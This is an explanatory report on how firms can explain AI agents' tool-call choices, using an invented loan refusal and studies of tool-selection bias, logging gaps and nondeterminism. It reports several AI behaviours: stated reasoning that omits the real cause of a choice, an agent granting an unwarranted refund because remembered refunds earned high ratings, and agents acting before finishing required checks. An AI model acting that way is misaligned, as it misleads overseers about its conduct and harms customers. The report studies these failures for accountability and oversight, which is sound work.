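# Explaining an AI model's tool-use choices to regulators and affected customers

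## What it means to explain a tool call

A language model takes in text and produces text. Firms now connect language models to other software so that the models can look up a customer's record, fill in a field on a form or pass a file to the next department. A model that works through a task in steps, calling software functions ("tools") and reading what they return, is an agent, and each request to run a function is a tool call. Banks, insurers, healthcare providers and governments are among those adopting agents. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that regulators ask for the most transparency in these sectors.

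When a tool call harms a customer, somebody will ask the firm why the model made it. The firm's records may suggest one reason, the model's own account another, and the actual cause may be a third. People who ask "why" about the same call also often want to know different things.

### How an agent makes a tool call

The model never runs anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes a contract: the application defines which operations exist, the model determines when and how to call them, and the application (or, for some tools, Anthropic's own servers) carries them out. The ordinary software that does this work around the model is the harness. One round runs as follows:

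1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the task, the results of any earlier steps and a schema for each tool. The schema is the tool's description: its name, its purpose and the fields it accepts.
2. The model writes. Many models first produce reasoning text, known as a chain of thought, and then a structured request that names one tool and fills in its fields.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the function, which may query a database or change a record.
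4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model writes again, either another call or a final answer. The loop stops when the model makes no further call.

The model receives the tool's schema and result but never the code behind the tool. If that code treats a number as an annual figure and the schema doesn't say so, the model can't get that information from the rest of the tool's definition. The schema is also part of the text from which the model produces its choice, so a developer who rewords a field description changes the model's input. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the start of the conversation.

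How much control the firm keeps over each call depends on the harness. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing them. Its specification recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call and that the calling software log tool use for audit. It does require the software that provides a tool to validate every input, but this validation may only check that the input is the right type, such as a number.

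A trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning text, calls and results in one run. The log is the part of the trajectory that the firm stored, and it can be much smaller. For example, OpenAI tells developers who use its reasoning models to pass the reasoning items back to the model with the tool results. A log that omits those items is missing part of the input the model received before its next call.

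### The running example

The following case is invented, and every later section uses it.

A lender processes loan applications in four stages: intake, validation, decision and posting. An agent prepares the applications. One applicant earns 4,000 a month and pays 1,200 on existing debts. Her debt payments are 30% of her income, below the lender's limit of 43%, so she qualifies.

The agent makes three wrong choices. It takes the debts from the record of another person with the same name, whose debt payments are 2,000 a month. It writes the monthly income, 4,000, into a field that the lender's software reads as annual income. And it writes these figures after the validation stage has run. That stage flags any annual income below 6,000, so it would have caught the 4,000. The decision stage then sets debts of 24,000 a year against an income of 4,000 a year, records a ratio of 600% and refuses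 the loan.

The arithmetic allows the two wrong figures to be taken apart:

| Figures in the application | Monthly debts | Monthly income, as the software reads it | Ratio | Against the 43% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,200 | 4,000 | 30% | Passes |
| Namesake's debts only | 2,000 | 4,000 | 50% | Fails |
| Monthly income in the annual field only | 1,200 | 333 | 360% | Fails |
| Both errors | 2,000 | 333 | 600% | Fails |

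Either error alone would have led to a refusal. An explanation that mentions only the income field is accurate but incomplete, and a lender that acted on it would correct the income, run the application again and refuse the same woman at 50%. Better timing would not have fixed everything either, because the check looks at income. It would have missed the namesake's debts unless whoever handled the flag also happened to look at the credit record.

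### Four questions in one

Asked about this refusal, "why did it do that?" can mean at least four things.

Explaining a tool call can mean saying *what happened*. This covers which tools the agent called, with what values and in what order, what came back, and the state in which the agent left the lender's systems. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of that state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an Anthropic engineering article on testing agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The flight is booked only if a reservation exists in the database. With a complete log and access to the databases, the lender can usually establish what happened.

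Explaining a tool call can mean saying what caused it. In this report, an actual cause is a factor that, if changed alone or with others, would have changed the choice or its probability. The table above covers the causes of the refusal but not those of the agent's choices, such as opening the namesake's record. The agent may have opened that record because the search tool listed it first, because the tool had no field for a date of birth, or because a line in the instructions favoured the record with the most recent entries. A log can contain all three facts without showing which of them affected the choice. The definition includes probability because a model given the same input twice may, by chance, make different calls.

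Explaining a tool call can mean reporting *the reason the model stated*. Suppose the model wrote, just before the call, that it was selecting the record whose name matched the application. It is easy to check that the model wrote this, but the sentence may not describe what produced the choice. Experiments have repeatedly found reasoning text that omits the factor that influenced the model's choice. A stated reason is faithful if it matches the actual cause and plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and it can easily be plausible without being faithful.

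Finally, it can mean *whether the action was justified*. The lender measures the call against a standard, such as a procedure that requires staff to match a date of birth before they use a credit record. Nobody needs to know how the model works internally to see that the agent fell short of that standard. A call can also have a cause but no justification when nothing visibly fails. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks for news of a late delivery and receives a refund. No error message appears and the customer may well be pleased, but the agent had no good ground for the refund. In the example, the agent had a stored memory of earlier refunds that earned high ratings.

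*Follow the Norm* (2026) uses Mark Bovens's account of accountability, from public administration, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. The paper counts people's attribution of moral agency to AI systems as an obstacle to accountability. In the loan case, the actor is the lender. The model's stated reason may help the lender explain the refusal, but it cannot replace the lender's own justification.

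An independent reviewer of a model may need a different explanation than a consumer who has been turned down for credit needs, as David Palmer of the US Federal Reserve Board observed at a Canadian forum on AI in finance. OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor, describes the forum in *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does*, which reports the participants' views and is not supervisory guidance. For the loan, the explanations would differ roughly as follows.

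The customer needs to know what happened in her case and whether it was right. A statement such as "We used debts of 2,000 a month, and they belong to someone else" gives her something to dispute, unlike the name of the tool. The model's stated reason could mislead her if the lender passes it on without testing it. She also wants to know what the decision means for her, and Raza and colleagues list consequences, along with cause and process, as one of the three things users keep asking about. US credit law requires the lender to give her specific reasons for the refusal.

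The engineer needs to know the cause because the repair depends on it. If the order of the search results led the model to pick the wrong record, rewriting the description of the income field won't fix the error.

The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the lender, needs the widest range of information. It needs evidence of what happened, an assessment of whether the action met the rules, and enough about the cause to judge how many other applicants the same fault has affected and whether the proposed repair will last. Stated reasons are useful to it mainly as claims that the lender has tested or has failed to test.

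### Explaining a prediction and explaining a sequence of actions

Lenders have used statistical models for decades, and well-developed methods exist for explaining their output. Two of the best known are SHAP and LIME. SHAP assigns each input a share of a single prediction. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour near one case and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. Both assume a fixed mapping, y = f(x), from one set of inputs to one output, and aim to identify which inputs counted most.

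If the lender applied such a method to its decision stage, it would find that the debt ratio drove the refusal. That is correct but unhelpful, because the fault lies in how the ratio came to be 600%. Applying the method to the agent's own steps helps less than one might hope. When the agent writes 2,000 into the debts field, the input that weighs most is presumably the credit record already in the conversation, which the agent copied accurately. The mistake came earlier, when the agent opened the wrong record, and a score for the later call does not reveal it. More generally, *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) notes that early errors in a chain of steps can spread through the steps that depend on them, and that methods built for static models are limited in such cases.

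In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of explanation. They write an agent's run as a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where *s* is the agent's internal state at each step, *a* the action it takes and *o* what it observes in return. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence. Explaining a single step means saying why the agent took that action at that point, given the alternatives open to it and everything already in its state. They argue that weights on the inputs can help explain this, but only together with the list of available actions, the state at that moment and some way of connecting the steps.

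Their experiments begin with a task that suits the older methods. The researchers used a simple classifier to sort job advertisements into IT and other work, then changed the inputs slightly to see whether the ranking of influential words held. The ranking held, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be an identical ranking. For a small neural network on the same task, the correlation was 0.61.

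They then studied two agents. One, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, worked through 50 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called TAU-bench. The other, built on GPT-4.1, attempted 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench and succeeded at only 2. GPT-5 read each trace without knowing whether the run had succeeded and marked it against six checks, including whether the agent chose a suitable tool, called it correctly and kept a consistent picture of the facts. On the airline tasks, the last of these checks stood out. GPT-5 found inconsistent tracking in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, and runs with the fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, against 73.5% for runs without it. The loan agent made a similar error. It carried a false fact forward, and each later step was reasonable given that fact.

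To compare the approaches directly, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, trained a small model to predict success from them and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP produced a sensible ranking of which marks mattered across all the runs, with alignment to the user's intent first and consistent tracking second, but it did not locate the failure in any particular run. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because six marks for a whole run contain no information about steps, so no method could have found the failing step from them. The ranking also needs careful reading, because incorrect tool calls came third even though runs with that mark succeeded more often than runs without it. The researchers suggest that those agents may have been attempting more complicated things.

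The numbers are also small. The published percentages for inconsistent tracking correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, which does not match the 22 failures and 28 successes that the paper reports for the same benchmark. Chaduvula and colleagues describe their conclusions as mainly correlational and note that the method relies on a model as judge and on complete traces. A mark for inconsistent tracking identifies what went wrong in a run, and perhaps which standard the agent breached, but not what caused the agent to do it. Chaduvula and colleagues also consider reasoning traces necessary but insufficient, and recommend comparing each stated intention with the call that followed and its result.

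So the case for looking at whole trajectories seems sound, but it would be too strong to conclude that weighing inputs has no place there. Qian and colleagues adapt the idea to a single action inside a run. They feed the history back to the model one component at a time and measure how probable the action becomes after each:

gain at step *i* = log p(action | history up to *i*) − log p(action | history up to *i* − 1)

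A large gain marks a step that pushed the model towards what it did. To find the words responsible, the researchers delete sentences from that step one by one and also test each sentence alone. In the loan case, the gain should be large at the step where the namesake's record enters the conversation. An investigator could then analyze the call that fetched the record in the same way, and work backwards to the search.

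The evidence for the method is thin so far. It comes from eight trajectories that the researchers constructed themselves, all from one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The method's top-ranked sentence was among the correct ones 94% of the time, but a sentence counted as correct when five human readers had all picked it as a likely influence on the action. That measures agreement with what people find plausible, so a method could score well and still miss the actual cause.

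## What sways a model's choice between tools

An agent may use one tool rather than another because only that tool has the right data or can handle the request, but other things also affect the choice. To find out what they are, researchers offer a model several tools that can all do the job and count how often it calls each one. If nothing else affected the choice, the calls would be spread about evenly. They rarely are, and much of the difference comes from details nobody would give as a reason, such as a tool's place in the list or the name of one of its fields.

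### Choosing between equivalent tools

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, built a test of this kind from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for software services. They assembled 10 groups of five services that perform the same task, such as weather forecasting or translation. For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that any of the five could satisfy, and the researchers removed requests that favoured one provider. Seven models then received every request five times, with the list of tools rotated by one place each time so that each tool came first once. Each time, the model wrote brief reasoning and made at most one call.

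To measure how uneven the choices were, the researchers used the total variation distance between the shares a model gave to the tools and equal shares. For K tools with shares P₁ to P_K, it is

δ = ½ × ( |P₁ − 1/K| + |P₂ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K| )

Suppose a model sends 60% of its calls to one tool and 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% to four others. An equal share would be 20%, so the differences are 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 points, which add up to 80. The formula halves this sum because every extra call to one tool is a call that another tool didn't get. The resulting distance of 0.40 means that 40% of the calls would have to go to different tools to make the shares equal. With five tools, the highest possible distance is 0.80, when one tool gets every call.

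Blankenstein and colleagues calculated the distance twice, once for the tools regardless of their position in the list, and once for the positions regardless of which tool was in each.

| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards places in the list | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
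| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |

The averages understate the effect. A model that always chose the first tool would score 0.80 for place and 0 for tool, because the rotation puts each tool first equally often. Its average would be only 0.40, and two of the seven models had averages of 0.377.

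A tool's position mattered most in the groups where no tool stood out. Five of the seven models tended to favour and neglect the same services, but GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA did not share this pattern. If a firm replaces one model with another, the same tool may therefore still get most of the calls.

The researchers then tried to find out why some tools did better. They recorded seven features of each service, including its age, its number of fields, the promotional words in its description and how closely the description resembled the requests. Resemblance to the requests was the best predictor, but a formula using all seven features accounted for only 14% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices and 39% in the best case, ToolLLaMA. With only 50 services in the data, seven random features would account for roughly 14% by chance.

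Changing the tools' text gave clearer results. Replacing all the tool and field descriptions with random text moved Gemini's distribution of choices by 0.45 on the same measure. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description moved it by 0.42, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved it by 0.34. Changing only names had smaller and less regular effects. These figures are averages over groups that behaved very differently. The swap reversed the two tools' popularity in one group and changed almost nothing in another.

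Choices became more uneven when the tools' names and descriptions were scrambled, and Gemini's distance from equal shares rose to more than 0.4. One might expect more even choices when a model has no useful information about its tools. Blankenstein and colleagues could not say what the remaining preferences were based on.

Exposure to a tool in training can change how often a model chooses it. The researchers took a small model, Qwen3-8B, and trained it further on about 3.5 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about a single language-identification service. The model chose that service 0.6% of the time before this training, 12.2% after a third of it, and 12.8% at the end. That is still below the 20% an equal share would have been, so exposure can't be the whole explanation.

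*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) offers a further sign of preferences that come from outside the conversation. With the list of tools removed, six open models were each asked ten times which tool they would use for a request. On average, 61% to 78% of a model's answers named the same tool, depending on the model. Some of this consistency is harmless, since a tool that reports the weather has an obvious name. But the models had no list to choose from, so the preference must have come from training. A lender that rents a model generally can't inspect its training data, and the lender's own log wouldn't reveal such a preference.

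### Changing one field at a time

Real tools usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected a model's choice. In a collection of 367,174 tools written for the Model Context Protocol, 169 records share the name "send_email" but have 78 different sets of fields. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) therefore built sets of tools that differed in exactly one respect: the name of the tool's server, the tool's own name, its description, or its fields. In August and September 2026, they tested five models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus) on five tasks, including sending an email, placing an order and getting the weather. Each task had 50 requests, and the researchers balanced the order of the tools.

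They needed a way to separate the effect of a field from the effect of a place in the list, and used a standard model of choice called the conditional logit. It gives each tool a score:

score of tool *i* = β · xᵢ + γᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the feature under test and 0 if it doesn't, β is the strength of that feature, and γᵢ is the advantage of standing in place *i* rather than in last place. The probability that the model picks the tool is its share of the exponentiated scores:

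P(tool *i*) = e^(score of *i*) / sum of e^(score) over all the tools

Take two tools, a schema effect of β = 1.5 and a first-place effect of γ₁ = 1.0.

- If the tool with the favoured schema stands first, the scores are 2.5 and 0. The model picks it with probability 12.18 / (12.18 + 1) = 92%.
- If it stands second, the scores are 1.5 for it and 1.0 for the other tool. The model picks it with probability 4.48 / (4.48 + 2.72) = 62%.

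A tool's position in the list is thus an actual cause in the sense of the first section, because changing it changes the probability that the model picks the tool by 30 points. That doesn't show whether position made the difference in a particular run. If the favoured tool was listed first and the model picked it, the model would probably still have picked it if it had been listed second.

How much list order matters also depends on how else the tools differ. If the two schemas were the same, the tool listed first would get 73% of the calls and the other 27%, a gap of 46 points. With a schema effect of 3.82, the favoured tool would get 99% of the calls when listed first and 94% when listed second, a gap of about 5 points. An investigator therefore can't attribute a fixed number of percentage points to list order.

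Li and colleagues measured a median of 3.82 for differences in fields, counting only the estimates they could clearly tell apart from zero. The median for server names was 1.48. Most models favoured tools with separate fields (one each for the customer, item and quantity) over tools that pack the same information into a single object. Descriptions that explain the fields also helped in most comparisons, but tool names seldom mattered. When two order-placing tools differed only in a name, all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials.

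The name of a single field can change which tool a model chooses. In one test, two email tools were alike except that one called the recipient's field "to" and the other called it "recipient_id". The models chose the tool with "recipient_id" in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the researchers renamed that field "receiver", the models chose the tool in 35% to 51% of trials, close to an even split. The word "receiver" appeared in none of the requests, so the models weren't simply matching words.

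Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" implies an identification number, whereas the requests supplied an email address. A further test supports this explanation. When both fields carried the same written description, the tool with "to" lost most of its advantage and was chosen between 50% and 60% of the time. The behaviour therefore looks less arbitrary than it does from the headline figure alone, since a person who saw only the two schemas might also avoid the tool that seemed to require a number. The inference was reasonable but wrong, and an engineer who compared the code behind the two tools would find nothing to explain the choice.

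The wording of the request also matters. For a task on the code-hosting site GitHub, one version of the request gave a code repository's owner and name separately, and another gave them as a single path. With the single path, every model's preference for separate fields weakened, and Qwen's reversed. An agent could therefore choose different tools for two customers who want the same thing but phrase it differently.

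*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) suggests that models do not always favour whatever comes first. Two small OpenAI models, offered two identical listings, picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. But in an exploratory part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. When Li and colleagues tested the same model on their order-placing task, it took the first tool every time the pair differed only in a name or a description. Wang's results are provisional, and the two set-ups differ in many details. Even so, list order evidently can push one model in opposite directions, so a firm would have to measure the effect on its own list before citing it.

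Both studies also use far simpler tasks than agents handle in practice. The model sees one request and makes one call, and no tool runs. Li and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could. They measured only what the models chose and did not look for the internal signal that triggers a call.

### The pull of earlier calls

When a model produces an agent's next tool call, its input includes the agent's earlier calls. In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2026) looked for regularities in these sequences of calls. They collected 322 runs, containing 6,014 calls, from an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which the agent moves between rooms and does school science experiments.

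Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the next call is. An even choice among eight tools has an entropy of 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. With no knowledge of earlier calls, the entropy of the next call was 3.50 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 11 tools. It fell to 2.52 bits (about 6 tools) given the previous call, and to 1.93 bits (about 4 tools) given the previous two. Some of the second drop probably comes from limited data, since many pairs of calls occur only a few times in a sample of this size, and whatever follows a rare pair looks predictable.

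Jia and Li call this pattern "tool usage inertia", but predictability alone doesn't show that habit is at work. In their runs, the agent followed a call to go somewhere with a call to look around 88.7% of the time, but most people would also look around on entering a room. Many tasks have a natural order, and an agent that follows it will be predictable even if each step depends entirely on the situation. To show that the earlier calls themselves influence the next one, an experimenter would have to change them while keeping the task's needs the same, which Jia and Li did not do.

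The main figures also come from that one simulated environment. A supplementary analysis covers 15,980 recorded sequences from ToolBench, a collection of real software services. The entropy of the next call, given the previous one, was 3.62 bits, compared with 10.64 bits for a random choice among all 1,595 tools. This difference is limited evidence that the order of calls matters, because the entropy would be well below 10.64 bits in any order if a few popular tools accounted for most of the calls.

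For the loan, the finding suggests checking whether the agent nearly always writes its figures right after it fetches a credit record. If it does, that sequence may have influenced when it wrote them in this case. Counting past runs would establish whether the pattern exists, but only a test could show that it had any effect.

Jia and Li use these regularities to save money. Their program predicts the next call from past sequences and, when the prediction seems good enough, runs the call without consulting the model. They capped the practice at 30% of calls. In a simulation of household tasks, the program made 1,076 of one agent's 3,605 calls. Some were mistakes. For example, the program tried to open a sink basin because in earlier runs an agent that had walked up to a container usually opened it next. If a firm's harness contains a similar shortcut, an investigator may spend a long time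 trying to explain the model's choice of a call when the shortcut made the call instead.

### When the tools differ

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that deliberately offered the model interchangeable tools, so it had no good reason to prefer one. In practice, firms usually give an agent tools that overlap but differ in ways that matter.

Li and colleagues tested how models choose when a difference between tools matters to the request. They offered two email tools, one of which had an extra, optional field for sending a copy to another person. When the request did not mention a copy, the models chose this tool about half the time and mostly took whichever tool was listed first. When the request asked for a copy to a stated address, all five models chose the tool with the extra field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. Wang similarly found that, for the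 smaller of the two OpenAI models, the advantage of being listed first disappeared when only one of the tools covered the region or language requested.

These results are strong evidence against the view that models choose tools on superficial grounds. The order of the tools had a large effect when the request left the choice open, but no effect when the request determined the choice. An investigator who knows that a model takes the first of two identical tools nine times out of ten still knows very little about why it chose one of two different tools.

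A clear requirement does not always decide which tool a model picks, however. Li and colleagues repeated the test with the copy field on a tool that also used the name "recipient_id". Gemini and Qwen still chose it every time, but the other three models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, the misleading name led them to pick the tool that could not send a copy, a failure the customer would notice.

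Models can also misjudge numerical limits. Wang gave models a choice between a tool whose limit was too low for the task and one that could handle it. With plain descriptions, GPT-5.4-nano picked the inadequate tool in 16% of trials. Most of these errors came from one task with a 300-megabyte file. One tool accepted files up to 5 megabytes and the other up to 2 gigabytes, and the model chose wrongly half the time. The larger GPT-5.4 mini made no such mistakes with plain descriptions, though Wang tried it on fewer tasks. Wang notes that the difficult cases often involved a change of units or a limit only slightly too low, but considers six applications too few to establish the cause. The loan agent's confusion of monthly and annual income is a similar kind of error.

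Anyone who writes a tool's description can exploit such effects. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports edits to descriptions that increased a tool's use as much as tenfold.

Suppose the lender in the loan case repairs its system by adding a second credit search that accepts a date of birth, and keeps the old one, which accepts only a name. If the instructions tell the agent to match the date of birth, only the new tool can do that. The copied-email results suggest that a current model would usually choose it, as long as its fields are clearly named. If the instructions only tell the agent to find the applicant's debts, both tools look suitable, and the order of the list or the wording of a field may determine which one the agent chooses. The investigator should therefore check what the instructions required before looking at the order of the tools.

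These experiments concern lists of tools, whereas the agent's original mistake was to pick the namesake's record from a list of search results. Order plausibly matters in both kinds of list, but the experiments can't show that it contributed to that mistake.

The lender would also have to measure any such effect on the version of the model that made the call. Blankenstein and colleagues noticed unusually erratic results from DeepSeek and traced them to an update the provider had made, without notice, between their runs. The model's reasoning text may not help either, because the researchers found in a preliminary look that models often gave no reason for picking one tool over another.

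When tools are interchangeable, a firm can avoid the problem by not letting the model make the final choice. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could do the job and a program pick one at random. This cut the average bias of GPT-4.1 mini from 0.38 to 0.09. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. The firm can fully explain the choice between the listed tools, because it was random. A random draw would be wrong for the two credit searches, because the search by name alone can still return the namesake.

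## Why the choice of record, format and pipeline stage is hard to reconstruct

The loan agent took its debt figure from another person's credit record, wrote a monthly income into an annual field, and entered both figures after the validation stage had run. To explain these choices, an investigator needs to know what the model had received before each one and what the surrounding software did with its output. If the lender keeps an ordinary log, it will contain the name, time and arguments of each tool call and the agent's closing message, but not the full results of the calls or the list of tools the model could have used.

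### The record

The model chooses from only some of a credit agency's records. It writes a search query, and the agency's software finds matching names, ranks them and often returns only the first few. The model then picks one of these candidates and requests the full record. If it retrieves the wrong record, the mistake can lie in the query, the matching, the ranking, the cut-off or the model's own pick.

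The ordinary log contains the query and the number of the record the agent opened, but not the other candidates. If the applicant's own record was missing from the search results, the model had no correct option and the engineer should repair the search. If her record was second in the results, with her date of birth beside it, the model had the right option and failed to choose it. Repeating the search months later won't settle which of these happened, because the agency may have changed its ranking or its data.

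A slightly different query can bring back different evidence without visibly changing the outcome. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes an agent that handled the same faulty data entry three times. Each time it called the same four tools in the same order and passed the case to a human. In two runs, its search for earlier fixes found a summary of 50 earlier cases, but in the other it used a slightly different search term and found nothing. A log of tool names would show three identical runs. Khatchadourian picked this case out afterwards and doesn't claim that the difference made any decision wrong.

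The example comes from a July 2026 experiment in which two models each worked through 100 invented financial cases three times. For each case, Khatchadourian calculated the share of the three runs that matched the most common version. The lowest possible share is 33%, when all three runs differ.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
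| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The last row overstates the differences that matter, because it counts any change of wording, even in the reason an agent gave for escalating a case. Even so, agents often reached the same decision by different routes. If the lender ran its agent again and got another refusal, it couldn't infer that the agent had opened the same record.

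### The format

If the lender's schema calls the field "income" without specifying the period, the model has to guess it. If a developer later renames the field "annual_income", an investigator who looks up the current schema will think the agent ignored a clear label, and the ordinary log contains nothing to correct that impression.

Software can also change a value after the model has written it. A harness may fill an empty field with a default, turn text into a number or rewrite a date, so that 03/04/2026 becomes 3 April in one system and 4 March in another. The value the model wrote, the value the harness sent and the value the lender's system stored can all differ. In the example, the agent itself wrote 4,000. But if the log holds only the number the lender's system received, the investigator can't rule out that the model wrote "4,000 per month" and the harness dropped the last two words.

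Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented compliance and data-repair tasks. When the software that ran the agents couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it supplied a default, "investigate" on the compliance tasks and "quarantine" on the others. The stored records don't distinguish these defaults from the models' own decisions. The logs also listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the software had never sent them a setting for temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's output. When an agent's decision varied between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool results empty.

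None of these faults involved a unit or a date, and because they come from one research project, they don't show how common the problem is in firms. But the project's purpose was to study whether agents repeat themselves, and its logs still contained values that no model had produced and no one had sent. A lender whose logging code received less scrutiny should check that code before blaming the model for a number.

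### The stage

The model, the harness or the lender's pipeline could have determined the order of events in the loan case. The model may have had the tool for writing figures from the start and used it late. The harness may have withheld that tool until validation was over. Or the pipeline may have started validation on a timer, without waiting for the agent. It is also possible that the agent sent the figures in time, but the call failed and the harness retried it after validation.

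The ordinary log shows that validation came before the figures, but all four explanations fit that order. To separate them, the investigator needs the list of tools on offer at each step, and that list can change during a run. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, include it in their description of an agent's state:

S = (G, C, M, Tools, E)

G is the goal, C is the conversation so far, M is any stored memory or retrieved documents, Tools is the set of tools available at that moment, and E is the state of the outside world, such as databases and the clock. Everything except the goal can change from one step to the next.

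Past runs won't show what set the order either. In one *DFAH-Bench* experiment, every case required the same four lookups, and two small models repeated the whole sequence exactly in all eight runs of each of the 99 groups that Khatchadourian could compare. A log of such runs would look the same whether a program had imposed the sequence or the model had chosen it.

If the model did control the timing, it may have acted too early, which is a common fault. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this fault in *From Evidence to Action* using SafeActBench, a set of 656 invented cases from six fields, including legal and financial operations. In 86 cases, the agent only judges an action that someone else proposes. In 175, it should investigate and then leave things as they are. Another 131 require a single action, such as a refund, and 264 require several actions that depend on each other.

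Each interactive case has a hidden list of facts that the agent must establish before it acts. A program compares this list with the agent's calls and their results. It accepts a fact only if the evidence concerns the right person or item, so the amount of one charge doesn't count as evidence of another charge's amount, even if the two are equal. By that standard, the record of someone with the same name as the applicant could not support a debt figure in the applicant's file.

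Lin and colleagues ran five models, each in two harnesses, three times per case. In the single-action cases, agents that acted did so before completing the required investigation in 37.0% to 66.9% of runs, depending on the model and harness. When they completed it first, they succeeded in 93% to 100% of runs for nine of the ten model-harness combinations, and in 83% for the other. In the cases that called for no action, agents stopped before investigating enough in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs.

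The harness made a large difference to one model's timing. With GLM-5.2, 66% of single-action runs failed in the ZCode harness because the agent acted too early, compared with 29% in the Inspect harness. The model's overall failure rate was about the same in both, because under Inspect it much more often took no action. For the other four models, the rate of early action differed by less than five percentage points between harnesses. The lender therefore can't treat bad timing as a fixed trait of its model, and it should record which harness version was running.

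Lin and colleagues also removed one decisive record from 43 single-action cases and reran three of the model and harness combinations. The agents acted less often, but still did so in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs in which they acted, they had called the tool that would normally return the missing record, though some of those calls may have come after the action. A log that omits tool results would show the lookup, and a reader could easily take it as proof that the agent had checked.

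SafeActBench measures whether the evidence for an action was available in the conversation, not whether the model relied on it, as Lin and colleagues state explicitly. An agent may read a date of birth and ignore it, and SafeActBench would still count the date as established. The required facts are also partly a matter of judgment. Two people who independently assessed a sample of 120 cases agreed 87% of the time on whether the agent's observations had established a given requirement. The checking program seems reliable, since reviewers disagreed with it on only 5 of 300 actions.

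### What disappears with time

An investigator who lacks evidence may try to recreate the run. If the applicant complains four months later, the credit agency will have updated both records. The namesake may have paid off a loan, so the figure of 2,000 may no longer appear anywhere. Developers may also have edited the agent's instructions and replaced its search tool. The lender can recover the old instructions and schemas from its version history only if the log records which versions the agent used.

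The model may have changed too. A provider can retire a hosted model, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers can also put a new version behind an unchanged name. This happened with DeepSeek during Blankenstein and colleagues' tool-choice experiments. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" that helps developers notice such changes. The lender can use it to show that the system has changed since it handled the loan, but can't get the old system back.

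Even if nothing has changed, the model may choose differently by chance. A model writes one token at a time and scores every possible next token. The software then usually draws a token at random, with probabilities calculated from the scores as in the conditional logit in the previous section, except that each score is first divided by the temperature. A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely.

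Suppose the model is about to write a record number. The token that starts the applicant's number has a score of 2.0, the one that starts the namesake's has 1.5, and no other token is likely. The chance of the wrong record is then:

- 38% at a temperature of 1
- 27% at a temperature of 0.5
- less than 1% at a temperature of 0.1

If the original run used a temperature of 1, a single re-run would have a 62% chance of opening the right record, and the engineer might conclude that the fault was gone. A few matching re-runs are also weak evidence that the agent always makes the same choice. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent which makes one choice 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will make the same choice throughout 73% of sets of three runs, but only 43% of sets of eight.

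Hosted models often give different outputs for the same input, even at a temperature of zero, where the software takes the token with the highest score. This is partly because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

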